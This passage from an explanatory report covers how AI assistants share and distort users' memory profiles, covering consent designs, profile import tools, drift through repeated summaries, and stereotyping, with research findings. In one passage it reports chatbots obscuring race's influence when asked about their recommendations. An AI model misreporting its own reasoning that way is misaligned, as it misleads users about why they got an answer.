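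Telling GPT-5 to protect privacy reduced the leaks, but the model also left out more of the facts recipients needed. Letting a model reason before answering worked better in a test with Qwen3, reducing leaks with little loss of needed facts. Training may help too. Schneier (2026), in *LLMs and Contextual Integrity*, quotes the abstract of a study that trained models to reason about what to share, using only 700 invented examples. The researchers reported substantially fewer inappropriate disclosures and no loss of task performance. But training can also make the problem worse. In *Privacy Collapse* (2026), a model fine-tuned to be helpful could bring up an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

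The CIMemories models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not hold for current assistants. The profiles were also invented, and another model judged what each message revealed. But each model was given around 84 facts that it should not have used, and that problem does not depend on how good the model is. AirGapAgent, a research system that *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* describes, avoids it by giving the agent only the data that the task requires, so a third party can't trick the agent into revealing the rest.

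A second experiment shows how an assistant with memory can draw more information out of the user. In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026) had a language model play 300 users, each with 24 personal attributes taken from US census data. Each user talked with an assistant over 80 sessions, once with memory and once without. By the later sessions, the conversation record revealed more of the attributes when memory was on, for all four models tested. The assistant with memory brought up something from an earlier session in 38% of its replies, and users often confirmed it or added details. In a pilot with eight real people, the record also revealed more with memory on.

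In this experiment, telling the assistant not to state or assume personal attributes did work. The record revealed about as much as it did without memory, and the answers kept most of their gain in quality. The result probably differs from CIMemories because the audience is different. A loan officer needs to be told the user's income, which the user already knows.

Refusing to answer gave the simulated users little protection. When they were told not to state their attributes, a refusal to discuss health insurance shifted the model's next guess towards "not covered" by 33 percentage points. Users without insurance also refused more often, so a refusal was some evidence that a user was uninsured. The same could happen in a handoff if the insurance agent sees "Ana declined to share her health information". The assistant can avoid this by sending the same response whether Ana has refused or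 the profile has no such entry.

### Four ways to give approval

With *blanket consent*, a person agrees once to everything, usually with a single switch. This suits someone who trusts one assistant and wants it to remember. One participant in the disability study would rather have ChatGPT remember everything, as long as nobody else can get into the account. A handoff to another company breaks that condition. Blanket consent is also hard to withdraw in part, since switching it off stops the useful handoffs along with the unwanted ones.

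With *per-handoff prompts*, the assistant shows the person the recipient and the entries to be shared, then waits for an answer. Google already requires this kind of review before Gemini calls a restaurant. A prompt gives the person a chance to catch a mistake, and Ana would probably have noticed "manages diabetes" if she had seen it. The drawback is that each prompt interrupts the person.

*Standing rules* replace most of these prompts. The user might decide, for example, that the agent may share food preferences with restaurants but must ask before sharing health information with anyone. *EP-Mem* (2026) builds such rules into an agent's memory and takes account of the relationship between the people involved. MindGuard is a proposal from a privacy hackathon that OpenAI held in Dublin in December 2025. OpenAI (2026) published the participants' ideas without endorsing them. MindGuard would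 run on the user's own device and block any request not covered by a rule or explicit consent. It could also send the recipient "synthetic neutral data" in place of the real information. Made-up data might be harmless on a shopping site, but on an insurance application it could leave Ana with cover that doesn't pay out.

Standing rules are hard to write because people can't foresee every use. When Taheri and colleagues discussed controls with one participant, the participant said they couldn't define in advance when a fact would be relevant, but they were sure their business assistant never needed to know about their diet. Rules about which contexts to keep apart may therefore be easier to write than rules about individual facts.

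A *permission token* is a small piece of signed data that records what its holder may access. Another hackathon team proposed sending the user's token with an agent's request and enforcing the limits through OAuth, a standard for granting limited access without sharing a password. The team designed this for employees querying company databases, but it would also suit profiles. Ana's token could let one meal planner read "foods to avoid" until Friday. If the planner asked a grocery agent for help, it would send the token with the request, and the system storing Ana's profile would refuse any access the token didn't allow.

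The check at the profile store matters most because a model can ignore limits that appear only in its instructions. A token also can't control data that the recipient has already fetched. When it expires on Friday, it stops new requests, but the planner may still have the copy it fetched on Thursday.

The last three methods work well together. Standing rules can cover routine handoffs, a prompt can handle the exceptions, and a token can carry the decision to each agent in the chain.

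### Consent fatigue and defaults that share less

The usual objection to asking for consent is that people stop reading the questions. With 5 to 20 tool calls per request, someone who makes three requests a day would face 15 to 60 prompts a day if the assistant asked about each call. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026) considers the burden of asking when it tests agents that book flights, rent apartments and do similar errands. Each agent holds 12 private details, including a health condition and a Social Security number. The simulated user always answers fully, so an agent that asks before every step can succeed at everything, but it has to interrupt the user several times per task. Real users are less patient than the simulated one. Of the eight people who discussed a control on each message for choosing whether the assistant should remember it, four didn't want the control, and one of them said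 they would never use it.

This is a good argument against asking about everything, but a weaker one against asking when the recipient is new, the entry is about health or money, or the assistant inferred the entry. If it asked only in these cases, Ana's assistant would have asked her one question before the meal plan and another before the insurance comparison. The default when a user doesn't answer is a more important design choice. A tired user will share everything if silence counts as consent, whereas the recipient can still ask for whatever is missing if it counts as refusal.

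Sharing less also has drawbacks. Tech Policy Press' *Forget Me, Forget Me Not* describes a hypothetical user who limits what an agent remembers and ends up in hospital after eating a spring roll with peanut sauce. Taheri and colleagues warn that memory is an accessibility feature for people who type slowly or are tired of explaining their disability, so they would be hurt most if companies weakened it. These objections apply mainly to limits on what an assistant remembers, and an assistant can remember a great deal while sending very little to others. A stated allergy is also an obvious candidate for a standing rule that sends it to any agent ordering food.

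Sending too much is usually harder to fix than sending too little. The meal planner can ask Ana whether she avoids any foods, but she can't make an insurer forget a diagnosis. One participant in the disability study keeps separate accounts because untangling information that has spread is harder than explaining something again.

### Keeping memories separate by setting

Some researchers want the software to do this separation. In *Mitigating Unintended Memory Use in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues sort a user's stored entries into fixed subject areas, areas that vary with the content, or a two-level tree. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) explains that earlier tests gave models one long list and left them to work out what was relevant.

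Separate areas would keep Ana's health entries away from an agent planning a holiday. They would help less with GPT-5's errors in the insurance appeal, where many of the unnecessary details, like the necessary ones, were about health. Sorting by subject also puts her father's diabetes in the same area as her own check-ups. The system would need to record whom each entry is about to avoid mixing up the two people.

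Others see the separation as a problem. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026) lists "siloed" user data among the limitations of current systems, because goals such as managing a chronic illness or supporting a relative involve several tools. But the same lab's *Portable Memory* project aims to let people share their memory selectively "by role, consent, and purpose". So the lab also wants limits on what each tool receives, as long as the user sets them.

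### Importing a whole profile

Moving to a rival assistant is the largest handoff most users will make, because the entire profile can go at once. Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* sets out the procedure for bringing over a memory summary:

1. The user opens Gemini's settings and chooses "Import memory to Gemini".
2. Gemini supplies a prompt, which the user copies and pastes into the old assistant.
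3. The old assistant writes out what it remembers about the user.
4. The user pastes this answer into a text field in Gemini and clicks "Add memory".

Google describes the material as preferences, "remembered facts & details" and general context. The old assistant's answer is ordinary text, so the user can delete or rewrite any line before adding it to Gemini, although Google's instructions don't include a review step. Gemini then puts the text into a new chat and uses it in later conversations.

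Users can also upload their full chat history to Google, as ZIP files of up to 5 GB each. Google's procedure has no step for choosing which conversations to upload. Users can later delete single chats or everything from one file, but by then Google has received them all. Google saves imported chats in the user's activity record and uses that record to improve its services, including by training AI models.

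As of April 2026, neither kind of import was available in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. Google also excluded under-18s and work or school accounts.

Anthropic's tool for Claude works in much the same way. The user asks the old assistant to write out what it knows about them and pastes the text into Claude, according to *AI Memory Belongs on Your Device*, a blog post by PebbleFlow, which sells a competing product. Anthropic labels the tool experimental. It imports summaries, while Google and Meta also let people import chat files from other services.

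### Does pasting a summary count as consent?

Google's demonstration of its import tool shows a pasted text that describes itself as "a durable synthesis" of someone's stored memories. In *A Durable Synthesis of You*, Gaertner (2026) objects that the old assistant assembled this synthesis from remarks made over months of chats, and that nobody wrote it. The ChatGPT study supports the objection, since the system had started 96% of the memory entries by itself.

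Pasting the text is still a deliberate act. A user who reads every line, deletes a few and then clicks "Add memory" has given fairly strong consent to the lines that remain. If the user copies and clicks without reading, they have agreed to the transfer but can hardly have given informed consent to each entry. Both users click the same button, so Google can't tell from the click which kind of consent it has.

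Even a careful reader may not be able to tell from the summary which entries the old assistant inferred, or from what. "Prefers low-sugar food" looks harmless, and Ana might leave it in without realising that it came from a question about her father. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) also cites research in which people shared sensitive information with chatbots while misunderstanding how companies use it.

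An import screen could get much closer to informed consent by listing the entries one by one, marking the inferred ones and leaving those unticked. Checking a 30-entry profile would take a few minutes. DTI's *A turning point for AI portability* (2026) raises a similar concern, asking whether companies will encourage users to move sensitive chat histories without safeguards, or even mislead them into doing so.

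### Selective Memory

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group in Washington, has built a free tool called Selective Memory that lets users choose what to pass on from their chat history. *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) describes how it works. The user first downloads their chat history from ChatGPT or Claude. The tool checks the file on the user's own computer, using keyword and pattern rules to flag conversations that may be sensitive, such as those that mention health, money or a location. The user then decides which conversations to keep and which passages to black out, and saves a clean file for the new service.

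Because the rules run locally, no additional company sees the chats while they are being sorted. Simple rules are also easy to inspect, and anyone can change them because the code is open. But a rule that looks for "diabetes" would flag a school essay on the subject and could miss "Dad's tablets". A keyword list might also miss a request for cheap recipes, from which the new assistant could draw the same conclusion about Ana's income as the old one did.

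What counts as sensitive also varies by place. Tech and Social Cohesion points out that ethnicity or attendance at a protest can put people in danger in cities such as Goma and Aleppo, and that a downloaded chat archive on a phone could put its owner at risk at a checkpoint. The tool also requires users to install Python, a programming language, and go through conversations one by one, which will put off most people with years of chats. CDT calls it "a demonstration to prompt action from prominent AI companies", and the process would be much easier if those companies let users choose what to pass on in their own export and import screens.

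### People in someone else's profile

Selective Memory leaves every choice to the account holder, but Ana's chats also contain information about her father. He never agreed to let an assistant store it and may not know the assistant exists. Google's import prompt makes transferring information about other people routine, because it asks for the user's relationships as well as their preferences.

An assistant can also record information about other people as if it were about the user. One person in the disability study does research for clients, and an assistant recorded them as an employee of organisations where they had never worked. The client lost some privacy and the user got a false entry, much as happened with Ana and her father.

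DTI's *Digging in on personal AI portability* (2024) quotes its principle that portability "should not extend to data that negatively impacts the privacy of others". The same principle excludes inferred data. Under DTI's current principles for AI, however, users should be able to move the personal data a service uses to customise its behaviour. This seems to include many inferred entries, so the two positions are hard to reconcile. Applied strictly, the older principle would also exclude much of what makes an assistant useful, since people often ask for help with their children, parents and colleagues.

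Asking everyone's permission isn't realistic either. If Ana's assistant asked her father for consent, it would reveal that she had discussed his illness with it. Contextual integrity is more useful here because it doesn't require an answer from him. He presumably told his daughter about his diabetes so that she could help, and asking an assistant about his medicine fits that purpose, but sending the information to her insurer doesn't.

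An assistant could leave entries about other people out of a handoff unless the task is for them. If Ana books a birthday dinner for her father, the restaurant agent needs to know that one guest wants a low-sugar meal, but not his name, his diagnosis or his relationship to her.

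## Passing a profile on without distorting it

An agent can choose the right entries to pass on and still distort them. If the agent booking the birthday dinner for Ana's father forwards "one guest wants a low-sugar meal" to the restaurant as "one diabetic guest", it has added a diagnosis that nobody gave it. The restaurant sees only the second version, so it can't check it against the original.

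### How an entry changes as agents retell it

An accurate entry about Ana's recipes could become an unsupported claim about her income in three small steps:

1. "On 3 November Ana asked for cheap recipes. She may be on a budget."
2. "Ana asked for cheap recipes and may be on a budget."
3. "Ana is on a budget."
4. "Ana has a low income."

The first rewrite drops the date, so a later recipient can't tell whether the entry is a week or two years old. The second drops "may" and the request for recipes, which was the only evidence. The third states a guess about her spending as a fact about her earnings. Each version differs only slightly from the one before it, and the agent that writes the fourth has only the third to work from.

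Early experiments on this kind of drift used translation. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small language models translate short English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. One text was about a lorry driver who was fined after his load of slabs fell off and wrecked a £50,000 car. After ten rounds through Thai, a bus had been fined $50,000. After 100, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation. On news articles, one of the models lost accuracy more than four times as fast through Thai as through French. Less random output and stricter prompts reduced the distortion. These models are far behind current ones, and nobody translates a profile 100 times, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

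Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, used a newer model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, and a task closer to a handoff. Each agent in a chain received a message and had to share the important parts with the next agent. They sent a 195-word news article about library renovations through 100 agents, and repeated this 100 times. On average, 8.8 of the 26 tracked details reached the end, and most of the losses came in the first 20 steps. The name of the city always survived, but only about a third of the dates did. Hedges, such as a remark that the budget was "likely to increase", had a half-life of one step.

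Retelling also made some claims sound less certain. The researchers sent ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, ranging from cautious to assertive, through the same process, and all ten converged at about 4.4 on a 10-point scale of certainty. If this happened to a profile, a guess about Ana's budget would sound about as reliable as a peanut allergy she had stated outright.

The damage was also hard to see in the final text. People remembered fewer facts from the retold versions than from the originals, yet rated the retold versions more credible and polished. Asking the last agent to rewrite the message for a human reader recovered almost none of what was lost.

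Direct tests on descriptions of people are scarce. The closest is *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), which followed an agent's stored memories through repeated rewriting. With each round, more of them gave the wrong time for an event or recorded something planned or uncertain as having happened. In one case, future plans became an ongoing activity. The researchers also gave three other models either a correct or a distorted memory and asked them questions about it. Compared with the correct memory, the distorted one raised the rate of wrong answers by 84 to 93 percentage points. Removing the memory did slightly more harm, but an agent with no entry can at least ask the user.

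*The Personalization Mirage* (2026) includes a small test in which models updated a user profile over eight messages. The prompt told them to keep earlier entries unless a new message directly contradicted them. The researchers say deployed memory systems have a similar bias towards keeping entries. They treat the test as a pilot because such a prompt makes a profile grow whatever the model does.

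### Summaries written from earlier summaries

A single assistant can also distort a profile in this way. *From Passive Retrieval to Active Memory Navigation* (2026) describes a research system that organises its notes by topic and writes a profile from them. At each update, a model is given the existing profile and the topic notes that have changed, and told to revise the profile within 2,000 characters rather than start from scratch. This keeps useful information from disappearing between updates, but the model also starts from whatever wording the last update left.

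Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured the harm done by basing each summary on the previous one. Liu made 56 small text games, called worlds, with hidden rules. In one of them, the screen shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps show how to set the dials. One button starts a timed operation and the other completes it, but the game includes no explanation of any of this. Each attempt, or "life", is scored from 0 to 5 and ends when the agent reaches the goal, triggers a rule that stops the game or runs out of moves.

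Each world's rules fit into 300 characters. A test model reached the goal in 95.8% of lives with a note of that length from the designer, and in 0.6% without one. A low score therefore means the agent doesn't know the rules, since it can follow them well enough once it knows them.

Liu then compared two ways of learning the rules. In the first, one agent played eight lives and kept its whole history. In the second, eight agents played one life each, and each then wrote a new note of at most 300 characters for the next. The starting situation changed every time, so a note was useful only if it contained something true of the whole world.

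All six models learned less in the chain than as a single agent. After eight generations, the chain had learned about as much as the single agent had after four lives, or after two and a half to three lives for two of the weaker models. Depending on the model, the chain gained 19% to 48% less than the single agent did from its history.

The chain could have done worse for three reasons: a new agent took over each time, the notes were short, and each writer relied on an earlier note. To separate these, Liu ran two more kinds of chain. In one, the writer of each note could read the full record of all earlier lives, but the next agent still received only 300 characters. In the other, each new agent received the full record itself. GPT-6.1 Sol had these average scores on the ten worlds where its loss was largest:

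| What the agent had when it played | Average score |
|---|---|
| A note written from the previous note and one life ($R$) | 1.65 |
| A note of the same length written from the full record ($C$) | 3.47 |
| The full record of earlier lives ($F$) | 4.29 |
| Its own memory of earlier lives ($M$) | 4.24 |

The total loss is the difference between the last row and the first, and it splits into three parts:

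$$\underbrace{M-R}_{2.59} = \underbrace{(M-F)}_{-0.05} + \underbrace{(F-C)}_{0.82} + \underbrace{(C-R)}_{1.82}$$

Changing the agent caused no loss. Shortening the record once lowered the score by 0.82 points, and writing notes from earlier notes lowered it by another 1.82, which is 70% of the total loss. Writing each note from the full record instead recovered that 70%. The same change recovered 82% of the loss for GPT-6 Astra, but only 40% for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra, which was also worse at summarising a full record.

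Liu chose these worlds because the losses there were large, and this choice may exaggerate the benefit. Across all 56 worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 points it had lost, or about 61%.

Changing the instructions for writing the note made little difference. On the same ten worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol's score went from 1.65 to 1.98 when Liu asked it to revise the inherited note, and to 1.57 when Liu asked for a ledger of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open. A longer note, of 1,500 characters, helped much more, raising the score to 3.83. Liu attributes this to having room for observations as well as conclusions.

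These notes concern the rules of a game, so applying the result to profiles of people is an inference. The inference is most plausible for conclusions that take several conversations to reach. In worlds that GPT-6.1 Sol could solve within two lives, the chain lost almost nothing. Similarly, an assistant can record that someone is vegetarian as soon as they say so. But to judge whether Ana is short of money, it would have to compare many chats, which a model can't do if it sees only the latest chat and an old summary.

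Liu's chains also differed from Ana's profile in their main fault, which was that the notes left out rules no agent had worked out yet. Only 4% to 6% of the facts in the two strongest models' late notes were wrong. But *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) found that repeated updating can introduce errors. Models that kept consolidating their notes on how to do tasks dropped useful details and added false rules. In a test of online shopping, such notes became less useful as they covered more experience, while the raw records did not.

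### What happens to "may" after four retellings

A short calculation shows why the source record matters for qualifiers. Assume that every rewrite has a 90% chance of keeping the "may" in "may be on a budget", independently of the others. If each summary comes from the one before, the word has to survive all four rewrites:

$$0.9^4 \approx 0.66$$

If each summary of a profile has a 90% chance of keeping a qualifier such as "may", and the assistant writes each summary from the previous one, the chance that the qualifier is still there after four summaries is about 66%. If the assistant goes back to the source record each time, the chance stays at 90% however many summaries came before, and a qualifier left out of one summary can return in the next.

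The gap is wider for a whole profile. With five uncertain entries, the chance that all of them keep their qualifiers through four retellings is $0.66^5$, or about 12%. If each summary is written from the record instead, the chance is $0.9^5$, or about 59%.

The 90% is an assumption and may be too high. Ghafouri and Ferrara found that hedges had a half-life of one step, which corresponds to about 50%. At that rate, a qualifier would survive four retellings only 6% of the time, and even a summary written from the record would lose it half the time. Rewrites by the same model are also unlikely to be independent. A model that habitually leaves out "may" will leave it out again when it rereads the chat, and it may also repeat a misreading it made when first writing the entry.

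### Does a more capable model repair a mistake?

Agents can avoid much of this by copying entries instead of summarising them. Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, tested how well models do that. Each message contained twelve facts about an invented work task, such as who was responsible, the deadline and the budget. A model passed it on six times, with instructions to reissue the complete message. Zeng compared ordinary prose, prose with an instruction to keep every fact and number exact, and three structured formats, including JSON, which labels each piece of information.

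The stronger of the two models, DeepSeek-v4-flash, kept at least 97.3% of the facts in every format, and all of them in prose when told to be exact. A much smaller model kept between 61% and 82%. It lost a fifth of the facts when it first converted a message to JSON, but fewer than 5 percentage points more over the next five steps, compared with nearly 22 points over those steps in ordinary prose.

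The stronger model did much better than the one in Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains mainly because it had a different task. Zeng asked for the whole message, while Ghafouri and Ferrara asked for the important parts, which makes it easy to drop a hedge as unimportant. The instruction to be exact also worked better than Liu's instructions because the message already contained the facts, whereas Liu's writers could not recover an observation that an earlier note had left out, whatever their instructions.

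But a model that copies well also copies mistakes. Zeng replaced one person's name with a wrong one after the third step. Three steps later, the wrong name was still there in 83% to 100% of the chains, depending on the format. The correct name survived about as often in chains that Zeng hadn't altered. The mistake did not measurably damage the other facts in the message. Zeng ran this part only with the small model, and nothing in the message could have exposed the wrong name, so the experiment didn't test whether a more capable model would have corrected it.

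Liu's experiment is more informative here, because each agent played its own life and could have found evidence against the note. When GPT-6.1 Sol inherited a wrong fact, it corrected the fact in its next note 16% of the time and repeated it 60% of the time. GPT-6 Astra corrected 20% and repeated 49%. More capable models therefore seem to lose less when passing information on, but they still repeat a false statement much more often than they correct it. The meal planner and the insurance agent would have even less reason to correct "manages diabetes", since neither has any evidence about Ana's health.

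### The privacy cost of keeping the record

An assistant has to keep the source record if it is to write every summary from it. Ana's questions about her father's medicine would stay on a company's servers for as long as the profile entry did, and anyone who got into her account could read the whole conversation. If she deleted the chat to prevent this, the assistant could no longer check the entry against it.

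Sending the full record to every recipient would be worse, because the meal planner would receive a conversation about a sick man just to confirm what Ana likes to eat. Liu's result doesn't require this. In the chain that recovered most of the loss, only the writer of each note read the full record, and the agent that played next got only a 300-character note. Ana's assistant can likewise keep the chats, write each summary from them and send out single entries. If the planner then uses a grocery agent, it can copy the entry word for word or have the agent request it from the assistant.

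An entry can also include a link to its source that only the assistant can open. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) presents WikiTrace, which links the lessons an agent has learned to records of the tasks they came from, so the agent can recheck those lessons. The researchers point out that a link makes checking possible but doesn't verify anything by itself. An outside recipient would have to ask the assistant to check the entry and trust its answer.

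*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a signed format for records of what agents did and said. The signature would let a recipient confirm that nobody had altered a record since it was signed. The recipient would still have to read the record to see whether it supports the entry, so Ana would give up some privacy. One sentence from the chat could be enough if it included the words "for my father".

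The chat record behind a profile entry is worth keeping mainly when the entry was inferred and could do harm if wrong. For an entry like "prefers metric units", the assistant can copy the user's words and delete the chat. But the chats behind riskier entries are often the most private, and in those cases it may be better to delete both the chat and the entry than to keep an entry nobody can check.

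### A sample entry for Ana

An entry is easier to pass on intact if its qualifications have fields of their own. For the request for recipes, a careful assistant could save this:

| Field | Ana's entry | What the field helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Asked for cheap recipes; may want low-cost dinners" | A request turning into a claim about her income |
| Subject | Ana | Confusion between Ana and the people she asks about |
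| Stated or inferred | Inferred | A recipient mistaking the assistant's guess for Ana's own words |
| Source | Chat 118, message 3, held by the assistant | An entry that nobody can trace or check |
| Date | 3 November 2026 | Old information passing for current information |
| Confidence | Low: one request, several possible reasons | A weak guess counting as much as an established fact |
| Permitted uses | Planning meals | The insurance agent using it to choose her cover |
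| Expiry | 3 February 2027 | A temporary need turning into a permanent trait |

In the diabetes entry, the subject would be Ana's father, and the permitted use would be answering Ana's questions about his care. An assistant that has to fill in the subject must work out whom the medicine is for, or ask. It could still get this wrong, but the mistake would be in a field that Ana could check quickly.

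The confidence field uses words because a number would mean little to another company's system. Wording such as "one request, several possible reasons" also lets the recipient see what would settle the question. As with permission tokens, the assistant has to enforce the permitted uses itself, by refusing to send the entry for any other purpose.

*Portable AI Memory (PAM)* (Gines, 2026), a published proposal for a file format for moving memories between assistants, already includes many of these fields. An entry can include its date, the source conversation and message, a confidence score and the agents that may read it. Another field records how the system obtained the entry, with separate values for what the user stated explicitly and what a language model inferred. A file can also record that one entry came from another, which would help people trace derived entries.

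PAM requires only the platform's name as provenance, so a file can be valid without the source message or a record of whether an entry was inferred. The format has no separate field for the person an entry is about, and its permissions cover who may read, change or delete an entry, but not for what purpose. Confidence scores can decline over time, but each system sets its own rate.

PAM includes a useful check for rewording. Every entry has a hash, a short code calculated from its wording, ignoring capital letters and extra spaces. If an agent changes "may want low-cost dinners" to "wants low-cost dinners", the code changes too. A recipient that has the original code can detect the change without seeing the chat. Matching codes show only that the wording is the same, not that the entry is true.

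Whatever format it arrives in, a recipient should treat an imported profile as information and never as instructions.

### What the conversation schema leaves out

Work on a common format has gone further for conversations than for profile entries. In 2024 the Data Transfer Initiative (DTI), the organisation behind the Trust Registry, began working with Inflection, which made the assistant Pi and was then turning to business customers. DTI's *An inflection point for personal AI portability* (2024) explains that users could already download their conversations from several assistants, but the companies had no shared structure for exporting or importing them. DTI and Inflection produced a data model for conversation histories.

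The Data Transfer Initiative (DTI) now publishes the AI Conversation Schema, a specification that defines what a file contains and how it is organised, so that one company's program can read another's file. According to DTI's *Open infrastructure*, the schema covers messages, context and metadata (information about the conversation, such as dates). A new assistant can therefore write its own profile from the source records.

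DTI's schema for conversation histories does not standardise the profile that the old assistant has already written. In *We Need to Control Personal AI Data*, Riley (2025), DTI's executive director, explains that DTI started with conversation histories because they were the most concrete case, and expected "memory" to need more complicated data models. The schema therefore covers less than DTI's principles, which include the data a service uses for customisation. In March 2026 DTI was still calling on companies to build shared tools for memories.

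Agents make this harder. The Data Transfer Initiative's *The shifting locus of AI portability* (2026) says that DTI can build a clean schema for chat histories because it knows where companies store them. The personal data that customises an agent is richer and harder to locate. It may be spread across the agent's memory, its files and the rules that limit what it may do.

Moving only the conversations would leave Ana's false diabetes entry behind. But if she had already corrected the entry on the old assistant's settings page, the correction might stay behind too, and the new assistant could repeat the mistake. The permitted uses and expiry dates she had set might not transfer either.

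Importing both the conversations and a summary could also duplicate information. DTI describes a similar problem with contacts, which multiply when people sync a phone with an email service because the export formats can't prevent duplicates. If the old summary contains "has a low income" and the new assistant draws the same conclusion from the chats, it may count the two as separate evidence. A source field in the summary would show that both came from the same request for recipes.

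## Keeping stereotypes out of profiles and out of their use

An agent can copy a profile entry word for word and still pass on a stereotype. The entry "has a low income" might reach every recipient unchanged, with its source and date attached, and still be a guess about the sort of person who asks for cheap recipes.

A *weak-cue guess* places someone in a group based on little evidence. For example, when Ana asked for cheap recipes, the assistant assumed she had a low income.

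*Gap-filling* means using beliefs about a group to supply missing details about a person. Ana has never mentioned her savings, her schooling or whether she pays bills on time, but a model that reads "has a low income" in her profile may answer as if she had.

*Irrelevant use* means letting an attribute, even a true one, affect a task where it should make no difference. If Ana really has a low income, that is a good reason to suggest lentils, but not to change the answer when she asks whether a symptom needs a doctor.

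Rewording the entry as "asked for cheap recipes" removes the guess. But if Ana later mentions that she earns very little, "has a low income" becomes a true entry based on what she said, and an agent can still fill gaps from it with stereotypes or use it where it is irrelevant. Checking entries for accuracy is therefore not enough to keep stereotypes out.

### Guessing which group someone belongs to

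Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tested whether ChatGPT would guess a user's politics from four opinions. Without naming a party, they gave one invented user views common among US Republican voters on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination, and gave another the opposite views. They then asked eight questions about other subjects. ChatGPT used "economy" and "local" more often with the first user, and "democracy" and "global" more often with the second. This happened whether the opinions were in ChatGPT's memory or in the user's standing instructions.

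The study is small, it used the older GPT-4o model, and ChatGPT's wording varies by chance. The researchers also picked opinions that divide the two parties, so those opinions are fairly strong evidence of how someone votes.

Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, had chatbots recommend universities and neighbourhoods to invented US users. Some users stated their race, while others only mentioned something associated with it, such as volunteering for an organisation that mainly serves Black communities. Both kinds of cue shifted the recommendations towards places with more people of the user's race, except for White users, whose results hardly changed. Stating race had the larger effect. When the researchers asked whether race had influenced the recommendations, the chatbots' replies tended to obscure its role.

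Users who gave no sign of their race got much the same recommendations as White users, so users of other races had to reveal more to get an equally good fit. These chatbots are two years out of date, but the result suggests that deleting every entry about group membership from a profile won't necessarily make recommendations neutral.

### Answers closer to the group than to the person

*Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how models fill gaps in what they know about a person, using the World Values Survey, an international poll about people's beliefs. Seven models answered 55 of the survey's questions on behalf of each of 1,000 respondents. In one condition, the model received a short profile listing the person's age, education, occupation, continent, social class and immigration status. For five of the seven models, the profile made the answers correlate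 better with the person's real ones.

The researchers then checked whether the models had captured the person or only the group. Let $h$ be the person's real answers, $m$ the model's answers and $c$ the typical answers of a group the person belongs to, such as people of a similar age. They counted the person as homogenized when

$$\lVert m-c\rVert < \lVert h-c\rVert$$

or in words, when the model's answers were nearer to the group's than the person's own answers were. Another member of the same group, picked at random, would meet this condition about half the time. GPT-5.1's answers met it for 80.8% of people and those of Qwen2.5-72B for 83.2%.

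When a model has only someone's age and job, moving towards the typical answer for such people may give the best guess available. But if an assistant acts on that guess as if the person had said it, anyone unusual gets treated as typical. Accuracy also can't explain the whole effect, because Qwen2.5-7B became less accurate with profiles and still homogenized 69.4% of people.

The form of the information made a large difference. When the same background details came up during a conversation of up to five turns, the average rate for all seven models fell from 66.2% to 43.8%. GPT-5.1's rate fell to 32.4%, although Qwen2.5-72B's stayed at 71.7%. A language model generated these conversations, but 80 real ones gave a similar result for three of the four models tested.

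Adding detail about a person to their profile can increase homogenization, even when the detail is accurate. In a small extra test, Zhong and colleagues turned some of each person's real survey answers into statements such as "this user strongly values family" and added them to the profile as simulated memory. GPT-5.1's rate of homogenization rose from 81.4% to 93.3%.

Zhong and colleagues call this result preliminary and give three reasons for caution. They tested only one model. They left the demographic profile in place, so the effect of the statements alone is unknown. Values also vary with age, class and region, so the statements may only have repeated what the profile already contained. The test is a reason to doubt that a few lines about someone's values will make a profile more individual, but it does not show that such lines generally cause stereotyping.

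### True entries in the wrong task

*The Personalization Trap* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gave 15 models questions from a standard test of emotional understanding, with and without a profile of the user. In one question, a man called Kevin unexpectedly learns that he will be promoted. The right answer is that he feels joy, and it should be the same whoever asks. Each of the 30 profiles had two versions, one with money and useful connections and one with economic or social barriers. Nine reviewers looked for questions whose answers might reasonably depend on a person's background, and the researchers dropped the nine questions flagged most.

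Adding a profile significantly changed the accuracy of 11 of the 15 models, nearly always lowering it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 90.9% of the questions correctly without a profile, 80.1% with an advantaged user's profile and 77.4% with a disadvantaged user's. Adding either profile lowered its accuracy far more than switching from the advantaged profile to the disadvantaged one. DeepSeek-R1 answered 84.9% correctly without a profile, 81.6% with the advantaged profile and 76.6% with the disadvantaged one. Seven models showed a significant gap between the two kinds of profile, and six of those were more accurate for the advantaged users.

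In a small trial, Fang and colleagues reduced the gap by training two small models on 500 examples in which the better answer did not rely on the user's background. With Gemma-2-2B, a 5.5-percentage-point lead for advantaged users became a 2.3-point lead for disadvantaged users. The model's score on an instruction-following test also fell from 59.5% to 55.4%.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested irrelevant use more broadly, giving 18 models 200 questions that they should answer without using certain entries from other parts of the user's life. The median model failed on 53% of the questions, GPT-5.2 on 4%, and a reasoning version of Qwen3 on 91%. These rates overstate the everyday risk, since the researchers searched for cases that make models fail and counted a failure if any one of three answers misused an entry. But when they gave the models a different person's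 memories, failures fell to between a half and a twelfth of the original rate, so the original entries caused most of them.

A common failure, similar to the mistakes about Kevin, is for the model to apply the user's own attributes to someone else the user asks about. Even an accurate entry about Ana's income could skew advice about a neighbour's money.

Even when needless personal details do not make an answer wrong, they can bother the user. *OP-Bench* (2026), another test of irrelevant use, cites earlier research in which unnecessary personal references made a system more tiring and more intrusive.

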